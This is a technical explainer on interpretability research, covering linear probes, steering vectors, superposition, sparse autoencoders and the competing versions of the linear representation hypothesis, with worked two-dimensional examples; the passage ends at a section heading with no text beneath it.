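# Linear probes, the linear representation hypothesis, and how research tools shape what interpretability looks for

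## Activations, features and directions

Interpretability is the branch of AI research that tries to explain how a trained neural network gets from its input to its output. The network is a long chain of arithmetic, and an automatic training process sets its adjustable numbers, called weights. No programmer decides where the network represents a concept such as "past tense" or "San Francisco", so researchers have to look for it. Very often they look for a direction, which is a particular mix of the numbers computed inside the network that rises when the concept is present and falls when it is absent. The linear representation hypothesis is the claim that networks represent features as directions, and it comes in several versions, some much stronger than others. *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (Lee, Canby and colleagues, 2026) found five papers that used the phrase up to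 the end of 2022 and 612 by December 2025. Many of the papers it then classified assume the hypothesis to justify a method and do not test it.

### From a token to an activation

Most of this work concerns transformers, the architecture behind large language models such as GPT, Gemini and Claude. These models predict how a text continues. They first split the text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and use a lookup table to convert each token into a list of numbers called its embedding. *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (Beckmann and Queloz, 2025) compares the embedding to a basic definition that ignores context. The token "bank" starts with the same embedding whether the text is about rivers or money.

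The list then passes through a stack of blocks, each with two layers. An attention layer brings in information from earlier positions in the text (so that "water" and "mud" can settle what kind of bank this is), and a multi-layer perceptron, or MLP, works on one position at a time. Neither layer replaces the list. Each computes a new list of the same length, and the model adds it to the old one, entry by entry. If x₀ is the embedding and f₁, f₂ and so on are the outputs of the layers, then after L layers the model holds

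x_L = x₀ + f₁ + f₂ + … + f_L.

*A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) calls this running sum the residual stream. It describes the stream as a communication channel because the stream does no processing itself and all the layers pass information to each other through it. After the last layer, a matrix turns the sum into a score for every possible next token, and a standard formula turns the scores into probabilities.

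An activation is the list of numbers that a network computes at one layer for one input position, treated as a vector. Some authors also use the word for a single number in the list. In the residual stream, the list has hundreds of entries in small models and can have tens of thousands in large ones. Recording the residual stream after each block of a 50-block model gives 50,000 vectors for a text of 1,000 tokens.

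There is no reason to expect any single number in the residual stream to mean something on its own. Every layer begins by multiplying the stream by a matrix and ends by adding to it, so one could rotate the whole space, rotate all the matrices to match, and get a model that behaves identically with quite different numbers in each slot. Inside an MLP, there is more reason to examine individual numbers, called neurons, because a nonlinear function acts on each one separately. Some neurons do respond to one recognisable thing, such as a curve in an image. But *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume et al., 2022) reports that in large language models such neurons seem to be rare, and that many neurons respond to several unrelated things. This is why researchers study combinations of numbers.

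### Measuring along a direction

A vector of n numbers is a point in n-dimensional space. When the numbers are activations, the space is called activation space. A direction is also a vector in that space, and a two-dimensional example is enough to show how researchers use one.

Suppose a network's activations each have only two numbers, and the direction d = (0.6, 0.8) stands for "this text is in French". A sentence produces the activation a = (2, 1). The dot product of two vectors multiplies them entry by entry and adds up the results, so a·d = 2 × 0.6 + 1 × 0.8 = 2.0. Because d has length 1, this number is also the distance that a reaches along d. The projection of a onto d is the point at that distance, 2.0 × (0.6, 0.8) = (1.2, 1.6). The rest of a, (0.8, −0.6), is at a right angle to d, so its dot product with d is zero.

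A second sentence produces b = (3, −1). It is longer than a, but b·d is only 1.0. If we set a threshold at 1.5, the points (x, y) where 0.6x + 0.8y = 1.5 form a straight line with a on one side and b on the other. In three dimensions the boundary would be a plane, and in general it is a hyperplane, a flat surface with one dimension fewer than the space around it. A hyperplane with every French sentence on one side and every non-French sentence on the other is called a separating hyperplane.

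The same arithmetic can be used to change activations. Adding 2d to b gives (4.2, 0.6), whose component along d is 3.0, so it is now across the boundary. Subtracting a's projection onto d from a, which is one form of ablation, leaves (0.8, −0.6), whose component along d is zero.

A subspace is the set of all points you can reach by adding up multiples of some chosen directions. One direction gives a line through the origin, and two usually give a plane. Transformers use subspaces heavily. Attention heads, the units that work in parallel within an attention layer, often operate on only 64 or 128 dimensions each, so two heads can write to separate subspaces of the residual stream without interfering, as Elhage and colleagues point out. A concept might also need a plane or a larger subspace rather than a single line.

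### What counts as a feature

"Feature" is probably the least settled term in the field. Lee and colleagues credit *Toy Models of Superposition* with popularizing the linear representation hypothesis, but even in that paper Elhage and colleagues concede that a satisfactory definition of "feature" is hard to find. They consider three: any function of the input, a property that people can understand, or a property to which a sufficiently large network would reliably dedicate a neuron. They wrote with the third in mind but warn against settling on a definition too early. All three have drawbacks. The first allows absurd features, such as "mentions cheese and has an odd number of commas". The second excludes anything that a network tracks but people can't understand, and the third depends on what a hypothetical network would do.

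In their survey, Lee and colleagues define a feature broadly, as any concept or relation in the input that researchers have tried to measure inside a network or to change by intervening there. Beckmann and Queloz, setting out the linear representation hypothesis, treat a feature as a direction that the model has learned to use in its predictions. That definition is convenient, but it means that no experiment could find a feature that is not a direction. Whether features are directions remains an open question only if a feature is defined as a property of the input or of the model's own processing (for instance, that it is about to refuse a request), which activations may encode as a direction or in some other form.

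The meaning of a reading along a direction also depends on what the direction represents. For a property that comes in degrees, such as loudness, Beckmann and Queloz interpret a larger reading as more of the property. For an entity that doesn't come in degrees, such as the Golden Gate Bridge, they interpret the reading as how strongly the model represents the input as involving that entity.

### Probes, steering, superposition and sparse autoencoders

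A linear probe is a linear classifier or regression that researchers train to predict a labelled property from activations. To look for French, they collect activations from French and English sentences and use an algorithm to find the weights w and constant c for which the sign of w·a + c matches the labels as often as possible. They then test the probe on new sentences. If it classifies 95% of them correctly, the property is linearly decodable to that accuracy on that dataset. This doesn't establish that later layers use the information, and Lee and colleagues complain that the literature often conflates decodability with use.

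Steering means adding a vector to a model's activations while it runs to change its behavior. In the best-known case, from 2024, Templeton and colleagues at Anthropic found a direction in Claude 3 Sonnet that responded to the Golden Gate Bridge across languages and even in images. Beckmann and Queloz recount that when the researchers held the direction's activation at ten times its normal maximum and asked the model about its physical form, it answered that it was the bridge. This kind of intervention gives evidence about whether the model uses a direction, which no probe can do. But an activation that high is far outside the normal range, so the demonstration leaves some doubt about what the direction does at normal strength.

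In superposition, a network stores more features than it has dimensions by giving them directions that overlap slightly. Two dimensions have room for only two directions at right angles, but three fit at 120 degrees to one another, a large overlap that makes the effect easy to see. If only the first feature is active, with strength 1, the readings along the three directions are 1, −0.5 and −0.5, and a network that sets negative numbers to zero recovers the correct values. If the first two are active together, each reads 0.5 instead of 1. This is called interference, and it does little harm if features are sparse, meaning seldom active. Elhage and colleagues trained tiny networks on artificial data to see whether they would learn such an arrangement. The networks had to fit five features into two dimensions. When all five were active most of the time, the network kept the two most important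 at right angles and dropped the rest. When the features were sparse, it stored more than two, with some interference.

A sparse autoencoder is a small network trained to rewrite activations as sums of a few directions from a large learned dictionary. Researchers use it to separate superposed features without labels. They collect activations from one layer over many texts and feed them into a hidden layer much wider than the activation. The network learns to reconstruct the original activation from that hidden layer, while a penalty keeps most of the hidden units at or near zero. Each hidden unit then corresponds to one direction, and researchers work out what it stands for from the texts that activate it most strongly. Templeton and colleagues found their Golden Gate Bridge feature this way. Researchers dispute whether the dictionary lists the model's own features. Beckmann and Queloz cite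 more recent reports of features that split up, absorb one another or reflect statistical accidents, along with several proposed fixes. The method can also only find directions, because it writes every activation as a sum of them.

### King minus man plus woman

Researchers were describing relationships between words as directions before the transformer was invented. Mikolov, Yih and Zweig (2013), in *Linguistic Regularities in Continuous Space Word Representations*, studied word vectors, one fixed list of numbers for each word, taken from a language model trained on 320 million words of broadcast news. The difference between the vectors for "apple" and "apples" was roughly the same as the difference between those for "car" and "cars", so they could solve analogies with arithmetic. To answer "man is to king as woman is to what?", they computed king − man + woman and looked for the word whose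 vector pointed most nearly the same way. This gave "queen", although nobody had trained the model on analogies. On a test of 8,000 grammatical questions, the method got 39.6% right with their best vectors and 16.5% with the best vectors from an older technique based on word counts. Guessing would get a small fraction of one per cent.

Pennington, Socher and Manning (2014) built a method, GloVe, around this regularity. GloVe fits word vectors to counts of how often words occur near each other, and its derivation builds in linear structure by requiring from the start that differences between vectors carry the information. The vectors scored 75.0% on the Google test, a set of 19,544 analogies.

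The Google test was also narrow. Gladkova, Drozd and Matsuoka (2016), in *Analogy-based Detection of Morphological and Semantic Relations With Word Embeddings*, pointed out that more than half of its semantic questions concern one relation, between a country and its capital. They assembled the Bigger Analogy Test Set (BATS), which has 99,200 questions on 40 relations, spread evenly over four kinds. GloVe vectors that they trained themselves scored 80.4% on the Google test and 28.5% on BATS. People often compare the BATS score with the original 75% instead, which understates the drop.

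The missing relations may have been absent from the vectors, or subtraction may have failed to find them. Drozd, Gladkova and Matsuoka (2016), in *Word Embeddings, Analogies, and Machine Learning*, tried a different search method. Instead of using the offset from one example pair, they used dozens of pairs to train a classifier to recognise the right class of answer (capitals, say). They then multiplied the classifier's score for each candidate by that candidate's similarity to the word in the question. The table gives their accuracies on BATS for GloVe and for Skip-Gram, another kind of word vector.

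| Kind of relation | GloVe, one offset | GloVe, classifier | Skip-Gram, one offset | Skip-Gram, classifier |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inflection (student, students) | 59.9% | 74.6% | 61.0% | 87.2% |
| World knowledge (Athens, Greece) | 31.5% | 40.6% | 26.5% | 43.6% |
| Word formation (life, lifeless) | 10.2% | 17.0% | 11.2% | 45.6% |
| Dictionary relations (sofa, couch) | 10.9% | 16.8% | 9.1% | 15.4% |

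With Skip-Gram, accuracy on word formation quadrupled without any change to the vectors, so they already contained much of the information that the offset missed. The classifier was a logistic regression, which draws a hyperplane, so it recovered this information linearly. The results contradict one particular linear idea, that a relation is the same constant offset for every pair. Accuracy on the dictionary relations stayed low under both methods, which could mean that the vectors lack those relations or that both methods miss them. Other word vectors also do poorly on them. *Wide range screening of algorithmic bias in word embedding models* (2019) compared seven sets, and none got above 10% on those relations, though its scoring accepted only one answer per question.

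Even the high scores may partly reflect things other than consistent offsets between words. The standard procedure excludes the three words in the question as answers. Drozd and colleagues cite experiments by Linzen (2016) in which accuracy fell to about zero without that rule, while taking the nearest neighbour of a singular noun gave the correct plural 70% of the time. A later analysis, *Analogies minus analogy test* (2020), attributes some of the high scores on world knowledge to the clustering of words by category, which can bring a sum close to the right answer even when the individual offsets are not aligned.

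Word vectors are an early, small example that raises the two questions that matter for today's much larger models. The first is whether all features are directions in activation space, or only some. The second is whether researchers who search with probes, steering vectors and sparse autoencoders would notice if many features were not directions.

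## What the linear representation hypothesis claims

Researchers use the name "linear representation hypothesis" for several claims, and evidence for one may be irrelevant to the others. To see how the claims differ, suppose that a language model tracks how formal a text is, so it tends to write "children" in a court judgment and "kids" in a text message. Suppose also that it tracks whether the text is in French, and that its activations consist of just two numbers.

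### Features as terms in a sum

Elhage and colleagues break the claim that networks represent features as directions into two properties. Decomposability means that one can describe an activation in terms of separate features, and that the meaning of each doesn't depend on the values of the others. Linearity means that each feature has a direction W, and that an activation is the sum of these directions, each multiplied by how active its feature is:

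a = x₁W₁ + x₂W₂ + …

*Relational Composition in Neural Networks* (Wattenberg and Viégas, 2024) also states the hypothesis as the claim that an activation is a weighted sum of feature vectors. If formality has the direction (1, 0) and French has the direction (1, 1) in the invented model, a text with formality 2 and French 1 has the activation 2 × (1, 0) + 1 × (1, 1) = (3, 1).

The hypothesis requires only that the model store features linearly. Elhage and colleagues expect the features themselves to be nonlinear functions of the input. For example, a model may need many layers of nonlinear computation to judge whether a text is formal.

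They also concede that whether a representation is linear depends on what you take the features to be. Suppose that legal texts have a value of 1 along some direction, casual texts 0 and ceremonial speeches −1. No threshold on that value separates formal texts from informal ones, so formality isn't linear there, but "legal rather than ceremonial" is. In a model trained on the board game Othello, linear probes did poorly at telling black pieces from white ones but very well at telling "mine" from "yours". Someone who can choose the features after seeing the activations can often find ones that are represented linearly.

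### Linear and one-dimensional

Chris Olah, who co-wrote that definition, later decided that it had combined two claims. In a note in Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2024), he separates the claim that features are one-dimensional from the claim that they behave linearly in the mathematical sense, and he considers the second much deeper. Linearity in this sense means that when features occur together, their vectors add, and that when a feature becomes more intense, its vector gets longer but keeps its direction. Neither condition requires a feature to be one-dimensional.

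Suppose that formality in a larger model is a range of registers, with legal, scientific and ceremonial language blending into one another. Suppose also that the model represents these registers along an arc in a plane. Such a curve, or a curved surface, is called a manifold. Each point on the arc stands for one register, and the line from the origin through that point, which Olah calls a ray, stands for the same register at different strengths. No single direction captures the whole range, but the representation is still linear in Olah's sense. It would not be linear if mildly legal and heavily legal texts were represented in different directions.

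A probe for "legal" would still find a direction in this model, because it is trained to detect one meaning chosen in advance, and that meaning has a ray. Olah therefore thinks that successful probes and steering vectors support mathematical linearity even if many features have several dimensions. They can't show whether a direction is a feature in its own right or one of infinitely many rays in a multidimensional feature. He suggests that continuity would be evidence for a single multidimensional feature, for instance if a model's representation of "midnight on Tuesday" lay between those of Tuesday and Wednesday. He expects most interpretability work to adapt easily to such features, but thinks a failure of mathematical linearity would reopen basic questions, including how to think about a network's weights. He isn't confident that any of these definitions will last.

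### Strong and weak versions

The hypothesis has a weak and a strong version, which differ in how many features they cover. Smith (2024) distinguished them in *The ‘strong’ feature hypothesis could be wrong*, a personal essay by a member of Google DeepMind's interpretability team. The weak version is that "some or many" of the features a network uses have directions of their own, while the strong version is that "all (or the vast majority of)" them do. Smith considered the weak version well supported and the strong one much more speculative, and warned that confirming many linear features does little to establish the strong version.

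Lee and colleagues restate the strong version as a claim about all features, without the parenthesis, so one counterexample would refute it. If the model used formality and no direction captured it, the claim would be false even if a direction captured French well. Lee and colleagues think counterexamples already exist, including the circles on which some language models arrange the days of the week. They are right if "direction" means one dimension per feature, but the days might still add and scale as Olah requires. Smith's wording is harder to refute, because "the vast majority" allows exceptions and nobody can count a model's features without first agreeing on what a feature is.

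The weak version has the opposite problem. Taken literally, it needs only a few confirmed examples to be true, and it makes no prediction about the next feature. If every attempt to find a direction for formality failed, its defenders could reply that formality wasn't one of the "some". Lee and colleagues find that most papers rely on this version, and add that even the confirmed examples don't generalize well. A direction that turns "king" into "queen" is poor evidence about gender bias in sentences about a nurse, although researchers might label both features "gender". A result for one model also may not hold for another with different training data or a different architecture.

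Smith separates both versions from monosemanticity, the further assumption that every direction represents something a person can understand in isolation. For example, a model might use one direction to count the steps of some internal procedure. That would fit the strong version, but a researcher looking at the texts that activate the direction might never work out what it does. Only the strong version and monosemanticity together imply that a large enough catalogue of features would completely describe a model, and Smith doubts both.

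### A claim that can fail

Lee and colleagues propose replacing the general hypothesis with many specific ones. Under their definition, a claim must specify a model, a location in it, a feature and a dataset. It must also specify how to score errors, how much error to tolerate, and whether it is about how the model forms a representation or how the model uses it.

For formation, let a(x) be the activation that input x produces at the chosen location, and f(x) the true value of the feature. The feature is linearly represented there if some matrix W and constant b satisfy

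average over the dataset of loss(W·a(x) + b, f(x)) ≤ ε,

where the loss measures the error on one example and ε is the tolerance. A claim about formality might name the residual stream after block 20, a collection of emails with formality labels, and a tolerance of 5% wrong answers. If the best linear map gets 12% wrong, the claim is false, and nobody can save it by saying that it was about other features.

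A claim that the model uses a representation also has to specify an intervention on the activation, such as adding a vector. The model uses the representation if the intervention changes its output in the way expected for that feature, here by making "children" more likely and "kids" less likely. A model can form a representation without using it, because earlier layers might compute formality as a by-product that has no effect on later layers.

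This definition is narrower than the one Elhage and colleagues gave, but looser in one respect. It requires only that a linear map can recover the feature, so an activation that isn't a sum of feature vectors could still qualify. Because W may have several rows, the map can recover a position in a plane as well as a position on a line. The definition is precise enough that each result covers only a single setting. Lee and colleagues say nobody can yet explain why some combinations of model, location, feature and dataset give linear representations and others don't.

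### Three claims about pairs of words

The best-known formal treatment is by Park, Choe and Veitch (2024). In a talk, *What (and Why) is a Linear Representation?*, Victor Veitch says he soon switched from asking whether the hypothesis was true to asking what it meant. He had found at least three different things called linear representations in the literature.

The formal treatment starts from counterfactual pairs, which are pairs of possible outputs that differ only in the concept of interest. For formality, these might be "kids" and "children", or "buy" and "purchase". Lee and colleagues summarize the three claims as follows:

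- **Subspace:** the differences between the members of all the pairs lie in a shared subspace, in the simplest case along one direction.
- **Measurement:** a linear probe can read the concept from an activation.
- **Intervention:** adding a vector to an activation changes the concept in the output.

Park and colleagues connect these claims at the model's last layer, where the arithmetic is simple. The model has an unembedding vector u(y) for each token y in its vocabulary, and the score of y is the dot product a·u(y). The formula that turns scores into probabilities makes each probability proportional to e raised to the score, so when we compare two tokens everything else cancels:

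log [P("children") / P("kids")] = a·(u("children") − u("kids")).

The difference between two unembedding vectors therefore acts as a probe. If the difference is (1, −1) for "children" minus "kids", the text with activation (3, 1) gives a readout of 3 − 1 = 2, which makes "children" e², or about 7.4, times as likely as "kids". The subspace claim leads to the measurement claim because, if the other formality pairs have the same difference, the same readout predicts the model's choice between "purchase" and "buy".

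To change formality without changing French, we need a different vector from the one that measures formality. Let the readout for French, the difference between "enfants" and "children", be (0, 1). Adding the formality readout (1, −1) to the activation (3, 1) gives (4, 0). This raises formality from 2 to 4 but lowers French from 1 to 0, so it also pushes the model towards English. Adding (1, 0) instead gives (4, 1), which raises formality to 3 and leaves French at 1.

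Formality and language are causally separable, which means either can vary while the other stays fixed. Park and colleagues require that an intervention on one such concept leave the other unchanged. To achieve this, they replace the ordinary dot product with a causal inner product, a different way of multiplying vectors, under which causally separable concepts are at right angles. They estimate this inner product from Σ, the covariance matrix of the unembedding vectors, which records how the vectors' entries vary together across the vocabulary. *When Language Representations Interact* (2026) describes an equivalent method, which multiplies every unembedding vector by Σ^(−1/2), a step called whitening, and then uses the ordinary dot product on the results.

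In the invented model, suppose that the vocabulary varies equally and independently along the two readouts. Then Σ has the rows (1, −1) and (−1, 2). Multiplying the formality steering vector (1, 0) by Σ gives the formality readout (1, −1), and multiplying the French steering vector (1, 1) by Σ gives the French readout (0, 1). The two steering vectors are 45 degrees apart under the ordinary dot product but at right angles under the causal inner product. The causal inner product therefore connects intervention to measurement by converting each feature's steering vector into its readout.

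It also gives another explanation of why features overlap, which is that some of the overlap comes from measuring angles with the wrong inner product. Elhage and colleagues attribute the overlap to models representing more features than they have dimensions. If a model does this, the new inner product can't remove all of the overlap.

Lee and colleagues point out that the theory's derivation covers only the last layer, while experiments tend to find the clearest linear structure in the middle of the network. They also note that the derivation requires counterfactual pairs, which are hard to form for a concept like the Golden Gate Bridge because it has no natural opposite.

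### Right angles in high dimensions

Park and colleagues supported the theory with measurements on Llama 2 7B, an open-weight language model from Meta. They found linear representations of several concepts, including gender and translation from English to French. They also found that the directions for causally separable concepts were nearly perpendicular under the causal inner product, but two random directions in a space with thousands of dimensions are also nearly perpendicular.

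The size of the effect depends on the number of dimensions, d. The squared entries of a vector of length 1 add up to 1, so a typical entry is about 1/√d in size. If we choose the axes so that the second vector lies along one of them, the cosine of the angle between the two vectors is one such entry. *Measuring Collective Semantic Change in Populations of Language Model Agents* (2026) gives a typical size of about 0.05 for 384 dimensions. For Llama 2 7B, which has 4,096 dimensions, it is about 0.016, or an angle within roughly one degree of 90, so finding formality and French at right angles in such a model would be weak evidence for anything.

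Lee and colleagues report that Golechha and Nandi raised this objection in 2024, and that related work found whitening can itself make random vectors nearly perpendicular. A later paper on categories by Park and colleagues found that the step from "animal" to "mammal" is nearly perpendicular to the vector for "animal". Lee and colleagues think the contrast with random vectors is again mostly automatic. If m is the "mammal" vector and a random vector r replaces "animal", then m·r is close to zero, so (m − r)·r is close to −‖r‖², which can't be zero. If m and r have the same length, the cosine between m − r and r is about −0.71, whatever the words mean.

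Concepts that aren't causally separable, such as formality and politeness, would provide more informative evidence. If the angle between them were clearly different from 90 degrees while the angle between formality and French stayed close to 90, chance would no longer explain the pattern. Even then, *Quasi-Orthogonality and Polysemy* (2025) notes that a right angle means only that the two readings don't interfere with each other under the chosen inner product. The concepts could still be logically related, or dependent on each other inside the model.

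If the causal inner product reflected the natural structure of the space, it should help align a model's representations of one language with those of another. A later paper, *Concepts Whisper* (2026), reports that across 17 models and four language pairs, directions from the causal geometry gave no measurable improvement over randomized directions with matching variances. This is evidence against one expected benefit of the geometry. The objections leave the last-layer algebra intact, but they remove much of the support that right angles seemed to give it.

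### Displacements, readouts and terms

The gap between measuring and steering is one case of a more general problem. *The Linear Representation Hypothesis Needs a Group Action* (Yao, Li and Liu, 2026) argues that researchers use "direction" for different kinds of mathematical object. Programs store them all as lists of numbers, and the difference appears only when the coordinates change.

If we double the first number in every activation of the invented model, so that (3, 1) becomes (6, 1), and adjust the later weights to compensate, the model behaves exactly as before. A displacement is a vector that leads from one activation to another, such as the (1, 0) we add to make a text more formal. Its first number also doubles, giving (2, 0). A readout's first number must halve instead, so the formality readout (1, −1) becomes (0.5, −1). It still gives the same answer, because (6, 1)·(0.5, −1)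 = 3 − 1 = 2. In general, if a matrix A changes the activations, a displacement v becomes Av and a readout w becomes A^(−T)w, where A^(−T) is the inverse transpose of A. A displacement and a readout that are identical in one set of coordinates will therefore usually differ in another.

Treating them as the same vector requires an inner product, and they will still match after a change of coordinates only if the change preserves that inner product, as a rotation does. Park and colleagues specify an inner product, but many papers use the ordinary dot product without comment. That choice is hard to defend in some parts of a transformer. Attention layers, for example, compare two sets of vectors, queries and keys, and any invertible change to the queries leaves the output the same if the keys change to compensate. The angle between two queries can therefore change without changing what the model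 computes.

A term in a sum transforms like a displacement. After the doubling, the activation is 2 × (2, 0) + 1 × (2, 1) = (6, 1), with the same coefficients as before. But a term's coefficient also depends on the other vectors in the set. In the original coordinates, (3, 1) is both 2 × (1, 0) + 1 × (1, 1) and 3 × (1, 0) + 1 × (0, 1). The vector for formality is (1, 0) in both sums, but its coefficient is 2 in the first and 3 in the second. Activations alone don't determine which set of vectors is right. Sparse autoencoders narrow the choice by preferring sums with few active terms, though Yao and colleagues say that this generally doesn't determine the set either.

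Elhage and colleagues argued that storing a feature linearly also makes it easy for the next layer to read. *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store* (2026) points out that researchers have often treated linear representation and linear accessibility as equivalent. However, the direction that stores a feature can differ greatly from the direction that reads it out. If the French direction moves from (1, 1) to (1, 0.1), close to formality's (1, 0), the readout that recovers formality and ignores French becomes (1, −10), about 84 degrees away from the formality direction. This readout is very long, so it would greatly magnify any noise in the activation. A limit on readout length would exclude this case.

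Yao and colleagues give a practical example from Arditi and colleagues, who estimated a vector for a model's refusal of requests. Arditi and colleagues added this vector to activations at its original length and, separately, removed the part of each activation along it. The vector's length affects only the addition. Both interventions worked, and both served as evidence for a single refusal direction. Yao and colleagues accept each operation but object to the unstated assumption that both tested the same object.

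### Features that don't form a dictionary

Even if each feature had a direction that the model reads and uses, the active features need not add up to the activation. Lucius Bushnaq, an interpretability researcher, makes this point by saying that a model's features need not form a dictionary for its activations.

Suppose a later layer of the invented model detects formal French letters by testing whether formality and French add up to more than 2.5. The readout for this sum is (1, −1) + (0, 1) = (1, 0), which gives 3 for the activation (3, 1), so the activation passes the test. "Formal French letter" is now a feature that the model reads linearly and uses. But formality and French already account for all of (3, 1), so adding a third term for the letter would make the sum overshoot the activation, while leaving it out would omit a feature that the model uses.

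Smith describes a related difficulty with coloured shapes. A model that handles three colours and three shapes separately needs six directions, but a large enough sparse autoencoder might learn nine, one for each combination. The autoencoder would reconstruct the activations well and still misdescribe how the model works. So the claim that activations are sums of features, which sparse autoencoders rely on, can be false even when features have linear readouts.

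### One set of results, several verdicts

In a hypothetical study of formality in a full-sized model, a linear probe on middle-layer activations classifies 94% of new emails correctly but does no better than chance on poems. Adding the probe's weights to the activations barely changes the model's wording. Adding the difference between the average formal and average informal activations makes the model's emails more formal without changing the language they are written in. These results would support some versions of the hypothesis but would not settle others.

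| Version | Verdict for formality |
|---|---|
| Activations are sums of feature directions (Elhage and colleagues) | Open. The steering result fits, but nobody has shown that the remaining terms exist. |
| Features add and scale (Olah) | Open until someone checks that stronger formality lengthens the vector without turning it. |
| Strong (Smith) | Survives this case. One success can't confirm it. |
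| Weak (Smith) | Supported by the emails. The failure on poems can't count against it. |
| Measurement and intervention (Park and colleagues) | Both hold for emails, with different vectors. The theorem that joins them covers only the last layer. |
| Formation, with 10% error allowed (Lee and colleagues) | True for emails and false for poems. |
| Use (Lee and colleagues) | Supported for emails when the intervention adds the difference in averages. The same claim fails when it adds the probe's weights. |

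## How a linear probe is fitted and what its accuracy shows

In the hypothetical study of formality, a linear probe got 94% of new emails right and did no better than chance on poems. The meaning of those numbers depends on how the researchers made the probe. Alain and Bengio (2016), in *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes*, introduced the method for networks that recognise images. They fitted a separate linear classifier to each layer and compared these probes to thermometers, because each probe measures one place without changing the network. In ResNet-50, the error rate was 99% for a probe on the raw image and 31% for a probe on the last block, and it fell at nearly every block in between.

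The later layers made information about the image easier for a linear classifier to use, but they added none, since everything they receive has passed through the earlier ones. Alain and Bengio trained their probes to predict the same categories as the network itself, but noted that a probe could predict any other label too. Researchers who study language models mostly use probes to predict these other labels.

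### Labels, layers and tokens

To build the formality probe, researchers need labeled texts, say 2,000 emails that people have marked as formal or informal. They run each email through the model, whose weights stay fixed, and save one activation. If each activation has 4,096 numbers, this gives a table with 2,000 rows, 4,096 columns and a label for each row.

To save one activation per email, a researcher has to choose a token or average over all of them. Many researchers choose the last token, because attention layers can bring information there from the whole text. But that activation also carries information about the last token itself. In *The Geometry of Truth*, Marks and Tegmark (2023) studied true and false statements using the activation at the closing punctuation mark. At the last word, the activations sometimes clustered by word, so statements ending in "China" were grouped together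 whether or not they were true.

Researchers also have to choose a layer, and they often try many. Nguyen, Hoang and colleagues (2025), in *Probing and Steering Evaluation Awareness of Language Models*, fitted 480 probes, one for each combination of six training datasets and 80 layers. They used scores on a single dataset to pick the best layer for each training dataset, then tested the selected probes further. Sadeghi and Becker (2026), in *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions*, instead chose a layer in advance, a little under halfway through each model, and checked afterwards that other layers would have done hardly any better.

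Before fitting the probe, researchers set aside part of the data, often a fifth, for the final test. Related texts should stay on the same side of this split. If two emails from one thread end up on opposite sides, the probe can do well by recognising the thread.

### Three ways to find the direction

The usual methods differ in how they choose the direction w and the constant c in the probe's score, w·a + c. The simplest takes the average activation of the formal emails, μ₁, and of the informal ones, μ₀, and subtracts:

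w = μ₁ − μ₀.

This is the difference of class means. The constant usually puts the boundary halfway between the two averages.

Linear discriminant analysis also takes into account how widely activations vary within each class. Let Σ be the covariance matrix of the activations within a class (in the last section, Σ described unembedding vectors instead). Its diagonal holds the variance of each number. The direction is

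w = Σ⁻¹(μ₁ − μ₀).

Multiplying by Σ⁻¹ reduces the weight on numbers that vary a lot for reasons unrelated to the label. If both classes are normally distributed with the same covariance, no other classifier separates them better.

Logistic regression makes no assumption about the shape of the classes. It converts the score into a probability,

P(formal | a) = 1 / (1 + e^(−(w·a + c))),

and searches for the w and c that minimise the average of −log P(correct label) plus a penalty β‖w‖², which discourages large weights. No formula gives the answer directly, but the problem is convex, so the search can't get stuck in a solution that is only locally best. Devbunova (2026), in *Is Evaluation Awareness Just Format Sensitivity?*, gives a typical recipe: take the residual stream at the last token, rescale each number to a standard range, and fit a logistic regression with a moderate penalty.

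The difference of means and the discriminant give the same direction if activations vary equally in every direction within each class. Marks and Tegmark prove that logistic regression approaches the discriminant if the classes are Gaussian with equal covariance and there is plenty of data. But researchers often have fewer examples than dimensions. Σ then has no inverse, so they have to adjust it before using the discriminant. Logistic regression can then separate the training examples perfectly, and as the penalty shrinks, it moves towards the boundary with the widest gap between the classes. The examples closest to that boundary determine its position, so the probe's direction may differ from the difference of means.

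The directions found by different fitting methods can be nearly identical or differ substantially. *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* (2026) compared the directions from logistic regression and the difference of means in two models. For compassion, the cosine similarity between the two directions averaged 0.99 in a Llama model and 0.98 in a Qwen model. For honesty, it averaged 0.94 in Llama but 0.80 in Qwen, where the honest and dishonest examples overlapped more.

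### Reading and steering

A cosine of 0.80 is an angle of about 37 degrees. To see how such a gap can arise, suppose each activation consists of two numbers, and the average activation is (0, 0) for informal emails and (2, 1) for formal ones. Within each class, the two numbers vary independently, with variance 4 for the first and 1 for the second.

The difference of means is (2, 1). For the discriminant, Σ⁻¹ divides the first number by 4 and the second by 1, which gives (0.5, 1). The cosine between them is

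(2 × 0.5 + 1 × 1) / (√5 × √1.25) = 2 / 2.5 = 0.8.

The first number has the bigger gap between the averages, but it is also noisier. Its standard deviation is 2 and the second number's is 1, so each gap is one standard deviation. The discriminant adjusts for this difference in noise, and the difference of means doesn't. If the values in each class follow a bell curve and the classes are equally common, the discriminant classifies 76% of emails correctly and the difference of means 73%.

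Steering is a different task. Adding (2, 1) to the average informal activation gives the average formal one. Raising the discriminant's score by the same amount, 2, by moving along the discriminant itself requires adding (0.8, 1.6). The resulting point and the formal average both score 2, so the probe does not distinguish them. But the first number has risen by 0.8 instead of 2, and the second by 1.6 instead of 1. A later layer that uses the first number would receive only a slight change in formality.

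The discriminant suits reading and the difference of means suits steering. Yao and colleagues draw the same distinction between readouts and displacements. Both methods give (1, 1) in units of standard deviations. In the original units, this becomes (2, 1) for a displacement and (0.5, 1) for a readout.

Real activations follow the same pattern, with exceptions. Sadeghi and Becker tested a whole family of directions between the two,

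w = (Σ + λI)⁻¹(μ₁ − μ₀),

where I is the identity matrix. A small λ gives something close to the discriminant and a very large one gives the difference of means. In the worked example, λ = 2.5 gives about (0.31, 0.29), which lies between them. They looked for truthfulness and sentiment in three models, and compared steering at strengths that disturbed the models' predictions on unrelated text equally.

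They scored the probes by AUROC, the probability that a random positive example gets a higher score than a random negative one, so guessing gives 0.5. The best probes reached 0.96 to 0.98 on held-out examples, while the difference of means reached 0.60 to 0.89. The directions that steered best were much closer to the difference of means than to the best probe. For truthfulness, the best probe direction had 21% to 64% of the steering effect of the difference of means. For sentiment, the two steered about equally well, and some directions between them steered 27% to 56% better. That advantage shrank or vanished when the same texts were used for probing and steering, so much of it probably came from using different texts.

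### Why a perfect fit to the training data is easy

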